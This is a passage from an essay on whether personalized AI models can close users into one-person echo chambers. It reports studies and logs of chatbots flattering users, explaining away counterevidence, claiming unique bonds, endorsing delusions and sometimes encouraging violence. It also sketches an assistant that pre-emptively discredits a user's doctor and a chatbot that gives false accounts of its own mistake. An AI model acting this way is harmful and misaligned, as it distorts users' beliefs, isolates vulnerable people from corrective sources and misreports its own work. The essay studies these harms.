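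Their opinions didn't change. But when they then read one article on each side, the chatbot users agreed with the article on their own side more than the opposing one by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for people who had used the search engine. The chatbot users' trust also leaned further toward their own side, though the difference was statistically clear only for a version of the chatbot that linked to its sources. Since the chatbot was neutral, these results suggest that users can make a conversation one-sided on their own.

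A second experiment, with 223 people, added a chatbot that leaned toward each person's stated opinion and another that leaned against it. The imbalance in people's questions was 43 points with the supportive chatbot, compared with 16 with the neutral one. The supportive chatbot also moved people's opinions 0.27 points on a six-point scale further in the direction they already leaned. Opinions didn't move with the neutral chatbot, though the difference between the two could just about be chance. People rated the supportive chatbot as hardly more biased than the neutral one. They did notice when a chatbot leaned against them, but that chatbot barely made their questions more balanced.

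This second experiment tested a simple kind of personalization, in which the chatbot's slant depended on one fact about the user. It is the only experiment here in which an assistant that took the user's side also made the user's next questions more one-sided. It lasted about 20 minutes, used a model from 2023 and assigned people their topics, so it gives little evidence of what happens over six months on a subject the user cares about.

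### When the chatbot gives way first

*Beyond One-Way Influence* tested fuller personalization, with less alarming results. The study recruited 266 Americans for debates on 50 topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. GPT-4o was instructed to argue against each person's opinion for at least ten minutes. One version had no information about the person. The other had the person's age, job, education, one-sentence self-description, answers to survey questions on related subjects and written argument on the topic. A control group read a fixed statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

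People in all three groups changed their views by similarly small amounts. On a five-point scale, the average change was 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalized one, and chance could explain the differences. The chatbots' positions shifted much more. They started on the opposite side from the user and ended 1.2 points closer to neutral without personal information and 1.5 points closer with it, a difference that could also be due to chance. The gap between person and chatbot halved, mostly because the chatbot's position changed.

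These figures count movement in either direction, so they don't show whether people became more extreme or less. Because the chatbot started as an opponent, the experiment can't show what happens when a chatbot agrees from the start. It does suggest that asking an assistant to argue the other side is an unreliable safeguard, since the opposition may fade within ten minutes. Participants underestimated how much the gap closed. They also rated the two chatbots as about equally sycophantic, so they didn't sense that one was using their personal details.

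### Conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs

The most important evidence against the loop comes from experiments in which a chatbot disagreed with people. Conspiracy beliefs seem likely to be closed to outside correction, as Pizzagate illustrates. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A chatbot then argued against the theory, responding to each person's reasons.

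In the first of two experiments, which used GPT-4, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, which used GPT-5.2, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who chatted about an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs. In the second experiment, 23 percent of those who began on the believing side of the scale ended on the disbelieving side. Two earlier experiments, from 2024, found similarly large effects.

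Costello and colleagues removed possible causes one at a time. The effect persisted when they told people in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds, when they presented the conversation as a debate, and when they instructed the chatbot only to inform. A single tailored message had about 79 percent of the effect of a conversation. The effect was much smaller only when the chatbot had to persuade without facts or arguments, in which case belief fell by just 3.8 points.

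Two further results are directly relevant to echo chambers. The conversation still lowered belief among people whose friends and family largely shared the theory, by 7.3 points relative to the control group. Having heard many counterarguments before made no detectable difference to the effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure to criticism usually teaches believers to dismiss it. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust.

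Most participants still believed their theory at the end, however, and all of them had volunteered for a study in which they would talk to an AI. The larger limitation is that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue. The results show what counterevidence can do once someone receives it, but Marta's assistant may never offer any. Personalization helped deliver the counterevidence in this study, since the chatbot tailored it to each person's reasons. No condition removed that tailoring, so its share of the effect is unknown.

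Chatbots can also push people toward conspiracy beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that people were not inherently less susceptible to an AI that misled them than to one that informed them. Instructing the misleading chatbot to give only accurate information made it far less effective, and later corrections undid its influence. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

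This is more encouraging than Chandra and colleagues' finding that true reports can still mislead. The difference may be due to subject matter. Few facts support most conspiracy theories, so a truthful chatbot soon runs out of facts to offer. But many facts support each side of an argument about diet or a quarrel between sisters, and an assistant could keep choosing among them for months. If closure does form around a single user, disputes like these seem a better place to look for it than conspiracy theories.

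Work on political persuasion also emphasizes arguments over knowledge of the listener. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, chatbots often outperform professional debaters with an incentive to win, and they change minds by producing large quantities of claims, evidence and reasoning. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, adding a personal profile raised the average opinion change by only 0.06 points. A profile may therefore do little to help an assistant change people's views, though it might still help keep those views in place by determining which arguments people see.

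### More alike on most questions, closed on a few

Other critics warn that people's opinions might grow more alike because hundreds of millions of them put their questions to the same few models. This is nearly the opposite of a private echo chamber. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* argues that these models' answers drift toward the average, reducing cultural, moral and creative differences, and that users' own work and opinions then do the same. It also lists echo chambers among the harms of these chatbots, and attributes both problems to a design in which one authoritative voice delivers a finished answer.

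The two predictions are compatible if they apply to different questions. When the assistant knows nothing relevant about the user and the question's wording doesn't reveal an opinion, everyone gets roughly the same default answer. Most questions are probably like this. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT's saved notes rarely recorded beliefs, and people seldom state an opinion before asking how to remove a stain or what a tax form means. The assistant has something to agree with only on the few subjects where users have made their views clear.

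Imagine that Marta and her sister disagree on 20 of 50 questions. Over a year, both put all 50 to the same assistant. On 17 of the disputed questions, neither has told the assistant her view, so it gives both the same default answer, which they come to accept. On the other three, say eating meat, vaccines and the sale of their mother's house, each has made her view clear and the assistant supports it. Someone who counted their disagreements before and after would conclude that the sisters had grown closer. But each is now surer of her view on the three remaining questions and harder to persuade.

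The two groups of questions may overlap, since notes about Marta's diet could also change an answer about flu shots. Convergence also carries a risk, because if the default answer is wrong, both sisters will be wrong and neither will be able to correct the other.

None of these experiments followed the same people on both kinds of question. To do that, researchers would need to start before participants had an assistant with memory, record which opinions they later revealed to it, and every few months present good evidence against both the views they had revealed and those they had not. If the explanation is right, participants would become more alike in the views they had not revealed, and the evidence would shift their revealed views less and less.

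## How an assistant can turn a user against other sources

The assistant's agreement made Marta overconfident, but three good trials would still have changed her mind. By October, she also had a reason to discount such trials before reading them. An assistant can give a user such a reason in an ordinary, helpful answer.

### How a warning can disarm an objection

Suppose a week before her October appointment, Marta writes, "My doctor wants to talk about my diet. What's she going to say?" The assistant replies, "Probably that red meat is bad for your heart. A lot of that research relies on people remembering what they ate, and food companies have paid for some of it." Marta asks, "So should I ignore whatever she shows me?" The assistant writes, "No, but ask who funded it. She means well, but most doctors get very little training in nutrition."

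Each of these remarks is defensible, and the assistant tells her not to ignore the doctor. But when the doctor produces a trial, Marta already has three reasons to dismiss it. One of them doesn't apply well to a trial, because the researchers decide who eats what. The assistant also gave her no similar warning about the enthusiasts who supplied most of its earlier answers.

*Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) describes a speaker who makes a claim and warns listeners that they will encounter contrary evidence. The speaker implies that this evidence is misleading, or that the claim already takes it into account. In one example, from 2015, the television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited. O'Reilly then gave his own explanation without offering an argument against Obama's.

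Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, sets out Begby's reasoning in detail. Applied to Marta, it has five steps:

1. Marta has good reason to believe what the assistant tells her about diet.
2. A source is worth believing only if it judges the evidence well, so she also has good reason to trust the assistant's view of the evidence as a whole.
3. The warning about the doctor is part of that view, so she can't consistently accept the claim and reject the warning.
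4. When the doctor presents the evidence, Marta treats it as something the assistant has already considered, and her confidence in the diet stays where it was.
5. She also has a reason to think that anyone who relies on this evidence is wrong or misinformed.

Begby calls this neutralization and distinguishes it from source discrediting, which targets the people who will raise the objection. The assistant did some of both by criticizing the research and the doctor's training.

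Suppose Marta is 80 percent confident that the diet is healthy, which is odds of 4 to 1. She thinks her doctor would object 80 percent of the time if the diet is unhealthy and 20 percent of the time if it is healthy. Without the warning, an objection would divide her odds by 4 and leave her at 50 percent. After the warning, she thinks a doctor with so little training would be just as likely to object to a healthy diet, so the objection leaves her at 80 percent.

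Her trust in the assistant can rise too. Say she is 50 percent sure that it understands how doctors think. She expects its prediction to come true 80 percent of the time if it does, and 40 percent of the time if it doesn't. When the doctor objects as predicted, she becomes 67 percent sure. Suppose she would be 90 percent confident in the diet if she knew the assistant understood doctors, and 70 percent if she knew it didn't. The doctor's objection then raises her confidence in the diet from 80 to 83 percent, which is the pattern Nguyen described in echo chambers.

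Marta mistakes an easy prediction for a hard one. Almost anyone could predict that a doctor will object to an all-meat diet, so the assistant's correct prediction should hardly affect her trust in the assistant.

Knowing about an objection in advance doesn't by itself weaken it. Begby argues that evidence we expect should change our beliefs less than evidence that surprises us. But suppose that a week before Marta's doctor objects to her diet, she becomes certain that the objection is coming, and she still thinks doctors mostly object to unhealthy diets. She should then lose confidence in the diet a week early. The warning protects her belief that the diet is healthy only if it comes with a reason why the doctor would object even to a healthy diet.

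Butzer accepts that preemption often persuades people, but he denies that it gives them a good reason to dismiss anything. If a stranger tells you that it is 2 p.m. and adds that other people may say 4 p.m., you should trust her less than if she had only told you the time. Begby thinks cases like this lack a plausible story about why the others would be wrong, which political and moral disputes usually provide. So Butzer imagines a passer-by who criticizes the US Supreme Court for overturning *Roe v. Wade* and warns that others will defend the decision. If the next person you ask does defend it, Butzer thinks it would be absurd to trust the passer-by more because she predicted this. The same warning from a professor of constitutional law might justify ignoring people in a bar, but only because the professor's expertise already justified it, and it would not justify ignoring an equally eminent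 scholar.

If Butzer is right, the warning gives Marta a good reason to discount her doctor only if she already had good reason to think the assistant is a better judge of nutrition research than her doctor is. Months of good recipes don't give her that reason, though they may well make her trust the assistant.

Preemption also has good uses. Begby thinks it can guide people through evidence too complicated for them to assess alone, as when a nurse warns new parents about alarming vaccine claims online. He calls the exploitative kind "epistemic grooming". According to *Prejudice*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also thinks preemption can "inoculate" prejudiced beliefs against contrary evidence. Nobody set out to exploit Marta, but the effect on her could be much the same as if someone had.

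It is less clear how well this works on real people. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, conspiracy believers who already knew the counterarguments were no harder to persuade than those who didn't, but the experiments did not test the effect of a trusted source explaining the criticism away beforehand.

### What 19 users' chat logs contained

Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some came through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Nine of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and three felt that someone was watching them. One died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

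The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as express romantic interest. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. In a sample of 560 judgments, the model's judgment matched that of the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time. One user wrote or received 31 percent of all the messages, so the rates below are averages in which each user counts equally.

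Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages according to the paper's introduction, but in more than 70 percent according to the caption of its main chart. Both figures include a lot of mild behavior, since the most common category, positive affirmation (65 percent of chatbot messages), includes simple reassurance. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of messages and restated the user's points in 36.3 percent.

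Four of the 28 codes are relevant to whether chatbots turned users against other evidence or other people.

| Code | Messages | Average share of the chatbot's or user's messages | Users with at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot explains away counterevidence | 6,145 | 2.7% | 16 of 19 |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection with the user | 19,940 | 7.7% | 17 of 19 |
| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | 10,390 | 3.6% | 15 of 19 |
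| User expresses isolation | 3,534 | 1.6% | 16 of 19 |

Explaining away counterevidence includes making excuses for it, picking only the favorable parts and changing the criteria after the fact. In the codebook's example, a chatbot assures a user that a failed first test doesn't count against their idea because they are still in "Phase 1". This protects the user's belief from the result without discrediting anyone.

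The code for a unique connection comes closer, because a chatbot claiming such a connection has to compare itself with other people. The codebook's example is "Even if no one else listens, I will keep speaking that truth back". A user who reads this often might conclude that other people don't listen. But no code covers disparaging other people directly, such as calling a user's sister jealous or their doctor corrupt, so the study can't show how often chatbots did this. The code about admiration describes something closer to the opposite, since a chatbot that tells users how much others respect them gives them no reason to distrust those people.

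The 2.7 percent figure is also uncertain. When the researchers checked 20 messages for this code, the majority of human raters found no dismissal of counterevidence in any of them. The model also rejected all 20 at the strict cutoff used for the final count, so the check included no confirmed cases. For the unique-connection code, human raters confirmed 7 of the 11 messages the model flagged. If that ratio held throughout, the true number would be closer to 13,000 than 20,000.

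One user's case is more informative than these counts. In conversations about whether AI was becoming sentient, this user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". A person who believes this has a reason to distrust anyone who denies it, which is how an echo chamber works. Moore and colleagues summarize the case only briefly, so it isn't clear whether the user stopped trusting the people whose accounts they had shared.

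A few users became hostile to particular people. One believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, so its employees had to die. Moore and colleagues thought that users and chatbots fed beliefs like this by writing about conscious chatbots being erased. They confirmed 82 messages expressing users' violent thoughts, nearly all from a handful of people. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17 and 33 percent.

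These numbers support only limited conclusions because all 19 logs came from users or families who reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether 2.7 percent is high. Coding each message with only the three before it as context would also miss slow preemption. If a chatbot criticized doctors in June and a user dismissed a doctor in October, no single message would show the connection.

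### The same conversations with newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models would have replied differently, using 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users' logs. They gave a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They then replaced that reply with the original one and tested the model again at the user's next message. GPT-5.1 scored the replies on 16 codes from the earlier study.

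| Model | Explained away counterevidence | Claimed a unique connection | Endorsed a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 22.4% | 50.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 5.7% | 13.4% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 6.9% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 12.0% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.1% | 19.9% | 61.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6.9% | 25.2% | 62.3% |

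The original chatbots' rates are so high because the researchers chose excerpts that showed each behavior. The repeat test of GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o did in that test. But a model's release date doesn't reliably predict how well it will do. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, explained away counterevidence in only 0.8 percent of replies, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so almost twice as often as GPT-4o. Companies have since released newer models than any in the table.

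In one exchange, a user noticed that something they remembered involving a car had never happened, and wondered whether the memory was a "vestibule vision", implanted to produce feelings they had asked for. Grok said it was, and that the vision hadn't needed a real event behind it. A fact that could have made the user doubt the story became part of it, much as Pizzagate believers took Welch's failure to find captive children as further proof.

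The tests could overstate the problem, because each model continued a conversation that another model had already led astray, and it might never have reached that point itself. They could also understate it, since 20 messages are few compared with the thousands some of these users exchanged. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 another 100 earlier messages, its rate on the relationship codes, which include claims of a unique connection, rose by about 6 percentage points, and its rate on the delusion codes rose by about 4. Its rate on the sycophancy codes, which include explaining away counterevidence, did not clearly change. Long conversations may therefore deepen attachment more than they produce new reasons for dismissing evidence, though the researchers tested the effect of length on only one model.

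### Allegations in court

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. Moore and colleagues list dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide among the allegations. Any of these harms can happen to someone who still trusts their family. An allegation that a chatbot had isolated a user from relatives would be closer to a claim that it had discredited them, but a court would still need to establish whether the chatbot caused the rift or the user had already withdrawn.

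Companies had begun to respond to such cases before these suits. In August 2025, OpenAI described changes meant to have ChatGPT respond with more empathy, direct people to crisis lines and send conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed likely to cause physical harm. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, said it would end open-ended roleplay for users under 18. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked chatbot companies for safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Crisis lines and human reviewers may help people in immediate danger but wouldn't help someone like Marta, whose conversations contain nothing that looks like an emergency.

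### Is "AI psychosis" a separate condition?

The American diagnostic manual describes delusions as beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. This is close to epistemic closure about a single belief. The World Health Organization's classification adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. Many other people hold Marta's views on meat and research funding, so by the second definition she isn't delusional, however firmly she holds them.

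*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis. The paper defines it as the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms, usually delusions, associated with intensive chatbot use. It uses "echo chamber of one" to mean a loop in which a user's messages shape the chatbot's replies and the replies shape the user's beliefs. This definition doesn't require distrust of outsiders, so it covers cases that Nguyen would not call echo chambers.

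One argument for a separate diagnosis is that the cases look unusual. People have long had delusions about technology. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Unlike those machines, a chatbot can reply, adding details to a delusion and helping to develop it. The nearest existing idea is *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues add that a recognized diagnosis might prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, as the recognition of gaming disorder drew attention to problem gaming. It would also give researchers agreed criteria for counting cases.

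On the other hand, a chatbot may be just another source of stress that can trigger a familiar illness, and doctors already have a diagnosis for brief psychotic episodes. The term "AI psychosis" also implies that AI caused the illness, which nobody has established. Someone who was already becoming ill might talk to a chatbot for hours and build delusions around it. The label could stigmatize patients or lead doctors to overlook other problems, such as a chatbot endlessly reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Au Yeung and colleagues leave the question open but argue that doctors, companies and regulators should act without waiting for an answer.

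The case for a new diagnosis looks weak until researchers can separate cause from coincidence. The evidence is mainly media reports, individual case reports and early observational data. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but such notes cannot confirm that it did.

Some reports also describe people who withdrew from human contact as they spent more time with a chatbot. People can stop seeing friends because they are busy, tired or infatuated, and still believe what those friends tell them, so withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot has discredited the friends. Au Yeung and colleagues propose that psychiatrists take a "technological history", with questions about how long patients use chatbots, whether the answers have influenced important beliefs, and how patients feel during periods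 without them. Also asking patients whom they have stopped believing, and when, would help distinguish withdrawal from distrust.

### Memory and ordinary users

These studies can't show whether memory contributed. ChatGPT's exported files include some messages that users never see, such as context the software gives the model. These messages can influence its replies, but Moore and colleagues removed them before the analysis. The *DelusionEval* tests didn't use memory systems. Moore and colleagues name memory across conversations as one possible reason GPT-4o behaved better in their tests than in the original logs, along with the instructions that companies add and differences between versions of the model. Their choice of harmful excerpts could also account for much of the gap. Repeating the tests with and without each user's saved notes would help separate these explanations.

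Some users created a kind of memory by hand. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. Others invented rituals and coded phrases to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. Built-in memory would make this continuity easier to achieve. But these users mostly wanted to preserve a relationship, and there is no sign that they used the messages to store warnings about other people.

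Even less is known about ordinary users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't cover how many were already ill or whether any had come to distrust other sources. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that no figures exist on people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. Anthropic has found that assistants sometimes validated users' stories of persecution, but that doesn't show what the users believed afterward.

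Marta would be missing from all the studies of harm. Her opinions are common, she shows no sign of psychosis, and she wouldn't volunteer her chat logs to researchers looking for people harmed by chatbots, because she thinks the assistant has helped her. People can report that a chatbot turned them against their doctor only after they start trusting the doctor again, though a relative could report it for them sooner.

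## Whether one user and one assistant can form an echo chamber

Even if Marta's assistant turned her against her doctor, the two might not form an echo chamber, because Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community, and one person and a piece of software would be an unusual one. Others use the term more loosely. The Center for Humane Technology, for example, titled a 2025 podcast episode about companion chatbots *Echo Chambers of One*. The choice of term affects the remedy, which could be supplying missing information, repairing trust, or getting someone away from a group that punishes doubters.

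### Testing Nguyen's conditions

The gap in trust between insiders and outsiders is the easiest condition to meet. By October, Marta believes the assistant about meat and doubts her doctor. She would presumably still let the same doctor set a broken wrist, but an echo chamber can be limited to one subject. Nguyen thinks he has seen echo chambers form around particular diets, exercise programs and philosophies of child-rearing.

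Marta also discredits outsiders, partly for reasons the assistant gave her. But the assistant doesn't consistently discredit them. Millions of other people use the same model, and if her doctor asked it about all-meat diets that afternoon, it might well recommend the trial Marta rejected. Rush Limbaugh, by contrast, attacked the mainstream media to all his listeners.

Echo chambers also make people trust insiders too much, and in a community that trust is mutual because members vouch for each other. Something similar can happen between a user and a chatbot. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play a chatbot, whose instructions ranged from encouraging the paranoia to asking questions about it. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across about 300 simulations,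 paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Both sides were language models, so the result doesn't show how strongly real people would react.

The condition that fits worst is that members must agree in order to belong, because it applies to the assistant but not to Marta. A group can shun someone who stops believing, but if Marta wrote that she had gone back to eating bread, the assistant would probably offer her a bread recipe. She, however, can get rid of an assistant that disagrees with her. Dohnány and colleagues point out that users who dislike a chatbot's persona can give it new instructions or start a fresh conversation.

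### A voice, a channel or a copy

Nguyen's definition also assumes that the insiders in an echo chamber have voices of their own. *Speaking to No One* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026) argues that a chatbot only appears to be someone. Brosnahan and Lipińska describe a user who asked a chatbot for a SHA-256 hash, a code calculated from a piece of data, and got a wrong one. When the user asked why, the chatbot's first explanation was a mix-up with another hash in its "cache", and its second was its own laziness. They regard both explanations as false. In their view, a user and a chatbot share the form of a relationship but no beliefs.

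This doesn't rule out an echo chamber, which can work without sincere insiders. Radio listeners, for example, can trust a host who privately believes nothing he says. Marta's trust in the assistant as a source is what matters.

Perhaps, though, the assistant only passes on other people's arguments. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) contrasts search engines, which display competing sources, with assistants that merge them into one authoritative answer. If the assistant is only a channel, Marta belongs to an ordinary echo chamber of meat enthusiasts she has never met, whose arguments reach her without their names. One could ask what she would do if the assistant began arguing against the diet. She trusts the assistant if she would change her mind with it, but she is loyal to the enthusiasts if she would leave it for an online forum that still praised the diet.

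Marta might also be hearing her own views repeated back to her. According to *When the Loop Closes* (2026), a chatbot reflects and elaborates on the user's existing ways of thinking, whereas a recommendation system selects information. Wang and colleagues found that most answers reversed when they reversed the user's stated preference, which supports this claim, at least for questions on which the profile contains a preference. But Marta's assistant also told her things she didn't know, such as the weakness of studies that rely on people remembering what they ate, so it does more than repeat her views, though her opinions influence what it adds.

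### Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, describes a "personal" echo chamber that forms around one individual. The argument starts with the problem of choosing experts in a field one doesn't understand. Often there is a test whose result anyone can judge. Outsiders can ask a self-declared axe-thrower to throw an axe. Someone who can't check an aeronautical engineer's equations can still see that planes rarely crash. Particle physics offers outsiders no direct test, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and their reactors work.

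A cognitive island is a field where only experts can recognize other experts, because it has no test of expertise that non-experts can apply and no link to a field that has one. Nguyen's main candidates are morality and aesthetics. The philosopher Michael Cholbi had argued that this makes moral advice useless, because anyone able to identify a good adviser wouldn't need the advice. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. He imagines an academic adviser whose arguments he usually comes to find better than his own, and a friend who can explain Nguyen's moral intuitions more clearly than Nguyen can. Both give him grounds for thinking they know more than he does.

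But he has to use his own judgment to decide that the arguments are better, and someone with bad judgment will be impressed by bad arguments. In Nguyen's example, enraged racists choose even more fanatical racists as advisers. The advisers' agreement then strengthens the judgment that the racists will use to choose their next adviser. Even people who are neither lazy nor malicious risk a runaway echo chamber when they rely on others to check their views, use those same views to decide whom to rely on, and have no independent way to discover a mistake.

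Blood tests and death rates eventually provide evidence about Marta's diet, so it isn't a true island, but that evidence arrives slowly and is hard for her to interpret. Nguyen calls such subjects cognitive swamps. Her quarrel with her sister over their mother's house is a better candidate for an island. In one of Nguyen's cases, a person hurt by a spouse's remark wonders whether they are overreacting, calls a trusted friend who agrees that the remark was malicious, and decides to bring it up. Nguyen adds that people can also learn from their friends' silence, because good friends would usually tell them if they had behaved badly. Marta can learn much less from an assistant's silence, because the assistant knows about the quarrel only from her.

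An adviser who adapts to the user makes the process faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Marta rates her sister's behavior at 6 on a scale from 0 (blameless) to 10 (unforgivable), when a fair rating would be 3. She talks to a friend who would rate it 7, and each conversation moves her halfway toward the friend's view. After seven conversations she is at 6.99, and this friend can never move her past 7. If she instead talks to an assistant that always takes a position one point harsher than hers, each conversation moves her up half a point, and after seven she is at 9.5. An assistant that only repeated her view would leave her at 6, though probably more certain. The danger is therefore greatest when the assistant builds on her view.

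Adaptation can also harm people whose judgment is mostly good. Nguyen describes a friend who talks him out of a Halloween costume that is racially insensitive in a way Nguyen can't see. The friend can help because he doesn't share that blind spot, whereas an assistant that had adapted to Nguyen might have praised the costume. Users may also trust an assistant about a family quarrel because its recipes and code have worked, but that success is no evidence of good judgment on matters they can't test.

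Nguyen sees no easy remedy. He discusses Bert Baumgaertner's proposal that people listen to everyone, without first filtering for expertise. In Baumgaertner's simulations, this helped only if confident people were more likely to be right. That assumption would be even less safe with chatbots, which sound fluent and confident whether or not they are accurate, as Dohnány and colleagues note.

This account shows that an echo chamber can form around one person, but it doesn't settle Marta's case. The runaway kind normally includes other people as advisers, and it can form without anyone discrediting outsiders as a class. Nguyen distinguishes it from the kind that Limbaugh built, which he calls "essentially social".

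### Objections to the concept

In *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs*, Bouwknegt agrees that echo chambers are "inherently social and network-related" and supports this with simulations by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall. The simulated people test a claim, honestly share their results with everyone and update their beliefs, but they give less weight to results from people whose beliefs are further from their own. The population often splits, and one group holds on to a false belief while ignoring everyone outside it.

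These simulations explain how groups form, but each simulated person applies the discounting rule alone. Because the rule bases trust on how close two beliefs are, an assistant that always adopted the user's belief would get full trust immediately, without having been right about anything. The simulations include no such assistant, but they suggest that a user could come to trust one source and ignore the rest without any fellow believers.

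Carey and Ventham object that the concept of an echo chamber fits almost any group, and they give the customers of a corner shop as one example. The customers share core beliefs, including that money can buy things, and every purchase reinforces them. If a man walks in and declares that money isn't real, a customer may go home and laugh about him. That mockery discredits an outsider, so the customers meet the definition. A university chemistry department also meets it when students explain a classmate's doubts about science by saying that he fell for clickbait. Carey and Ventham quote a 1944 American manual that advised saboteurs to keep reopening decisions from the last meeting, to show why groups need to treat some questions as settled.

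Cardiff University's blog post *Am I in an echo chamber?* offers a narrower definition, in which an echo chamber dismisses outsiders for being outsiders, while a healthy community tries to dismiss people only for being unreliable. Wilhelm's claim would sound just as absurd from a regular customer, so the shop no longer counts as an echo chamber. The post concedes that an echo chamber can disguise its policy by inventing reasons to consider outsiders unreliable. Marta's question about who funded the trial could be a legitimate check or such a disguise. It was a check if she would take the results seriously after learning that a neutral charity had paid for the trial, and a disguise if she would immediately find another reason to reject them.

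Carey and Ventham would rather drop the term "echo chamber" and ask directly when distrust is justified. That is the right question for judging whether Marta is being reasonable, but answering it doesn't explain what keeps her distrust going, which her sister would need to know to help.

Jennifer Lackey argues in *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology* that echo chambers aren't bad in themselves. When people complain that Donald Trump watches only Fox News and similar sources, she thinks the problem is the content of what he watches, not the closed structure. Carey and Ventham describe two replies. Christopher Ranalli and Finlay Malcolm argue that even an echo chamber full of truths harms its members, because it keeps them from engaging with serious objections and so leaves them with weaker reasons for their beliefs. Meredith Sheeks argues that people can't know whether their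 bubble is a good one without leaving it, at least for a while.

Lackey's position is harder to apply to a personalized assistant than to a television channel. Fox News shows every viewer the same content, so anyone can watch it and judge that content. An assistant may give Marta and her sister opposite answers about the same quarrel, so whether its content is good depends partly on who is asking. Assessing the content Marta receives therefore requires examining a structural feature, how the assistant adapts to her.

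### How a group differs from a single user

| | Group | One user and an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Members hear the same broadcasts or read the same posts | Each user gets different answers |
| Fellow members | They may shun doubters, but may also defect | None |
| Leader | Often gains from followers' distrust of outsiders | The company gains from continued use, whatever the user believes |
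| Public traces | Broadcasts, posts and a shared vocabulary | Usually none |
| Ways out | Rebuilding beliefs and trusting an outsider | The same, but with no group to leave |

Members of a group can strengthen its shared belief by correcting anyone who begins to waver, but any of them might also lose faith and explain why to the rest. Marta will never see another believer leave. But her assistant won't press her to keep believing, because chatbots tend to reverse their position too readily when a user challenges them, according to Dohnány and colleagues. If she expressed serious doubt, that might be enough to make it agree with her doctor.

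Nguyen thinks that people probably set up, or at least maintain, most echo chambers on purpose, because controlling whom others trust gives them power. An assistant's maker has a motive to keep Marta subscribed but none to make her distrust cardiologists, so her distrust would be a by-product. Without a scheming leader, Marta is less likely to be deliberately exploited, but she also lacks one possible way out, because followers sometimes lose faith when they discover what their leader stood to gain.

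Nguyen describes escaping through a "social epistemic reboot", in which people suspend their beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and start again by giving every source a fair hearing. Derek Black, the former neo-Nazi, did something like this when he immersed himself in the pop culture, Arabic literature and mainstream news that he had missed. Marta would have less to rebuild, because she grew up trusting doctors and her distrust is a few months old and limited to food.

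Starting a new chat would not be enough, however, because Marta's first few questions would reveal her opinions again. Some users also find it painful to stop, which Brosnahan and Lipińska explain can feel like breaking off a relationship. They say that users disappointed by a chatbot may decide that it is being suppressed rather than conclude that nobody is there. *Your Own Private Truman Show*, a lesson from The Bullshit Machines' online course, predicts that people who get used to agreeable chatbots will become intolerant of contradiction, which would make it harder for Marta to listen to her sister. *Beyond One-Way Influence* warns that users who do discover that a chatbot has been mirroring them may lose trust in digital sources more broadly.

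### "Filter Babel" and the loss of a common language

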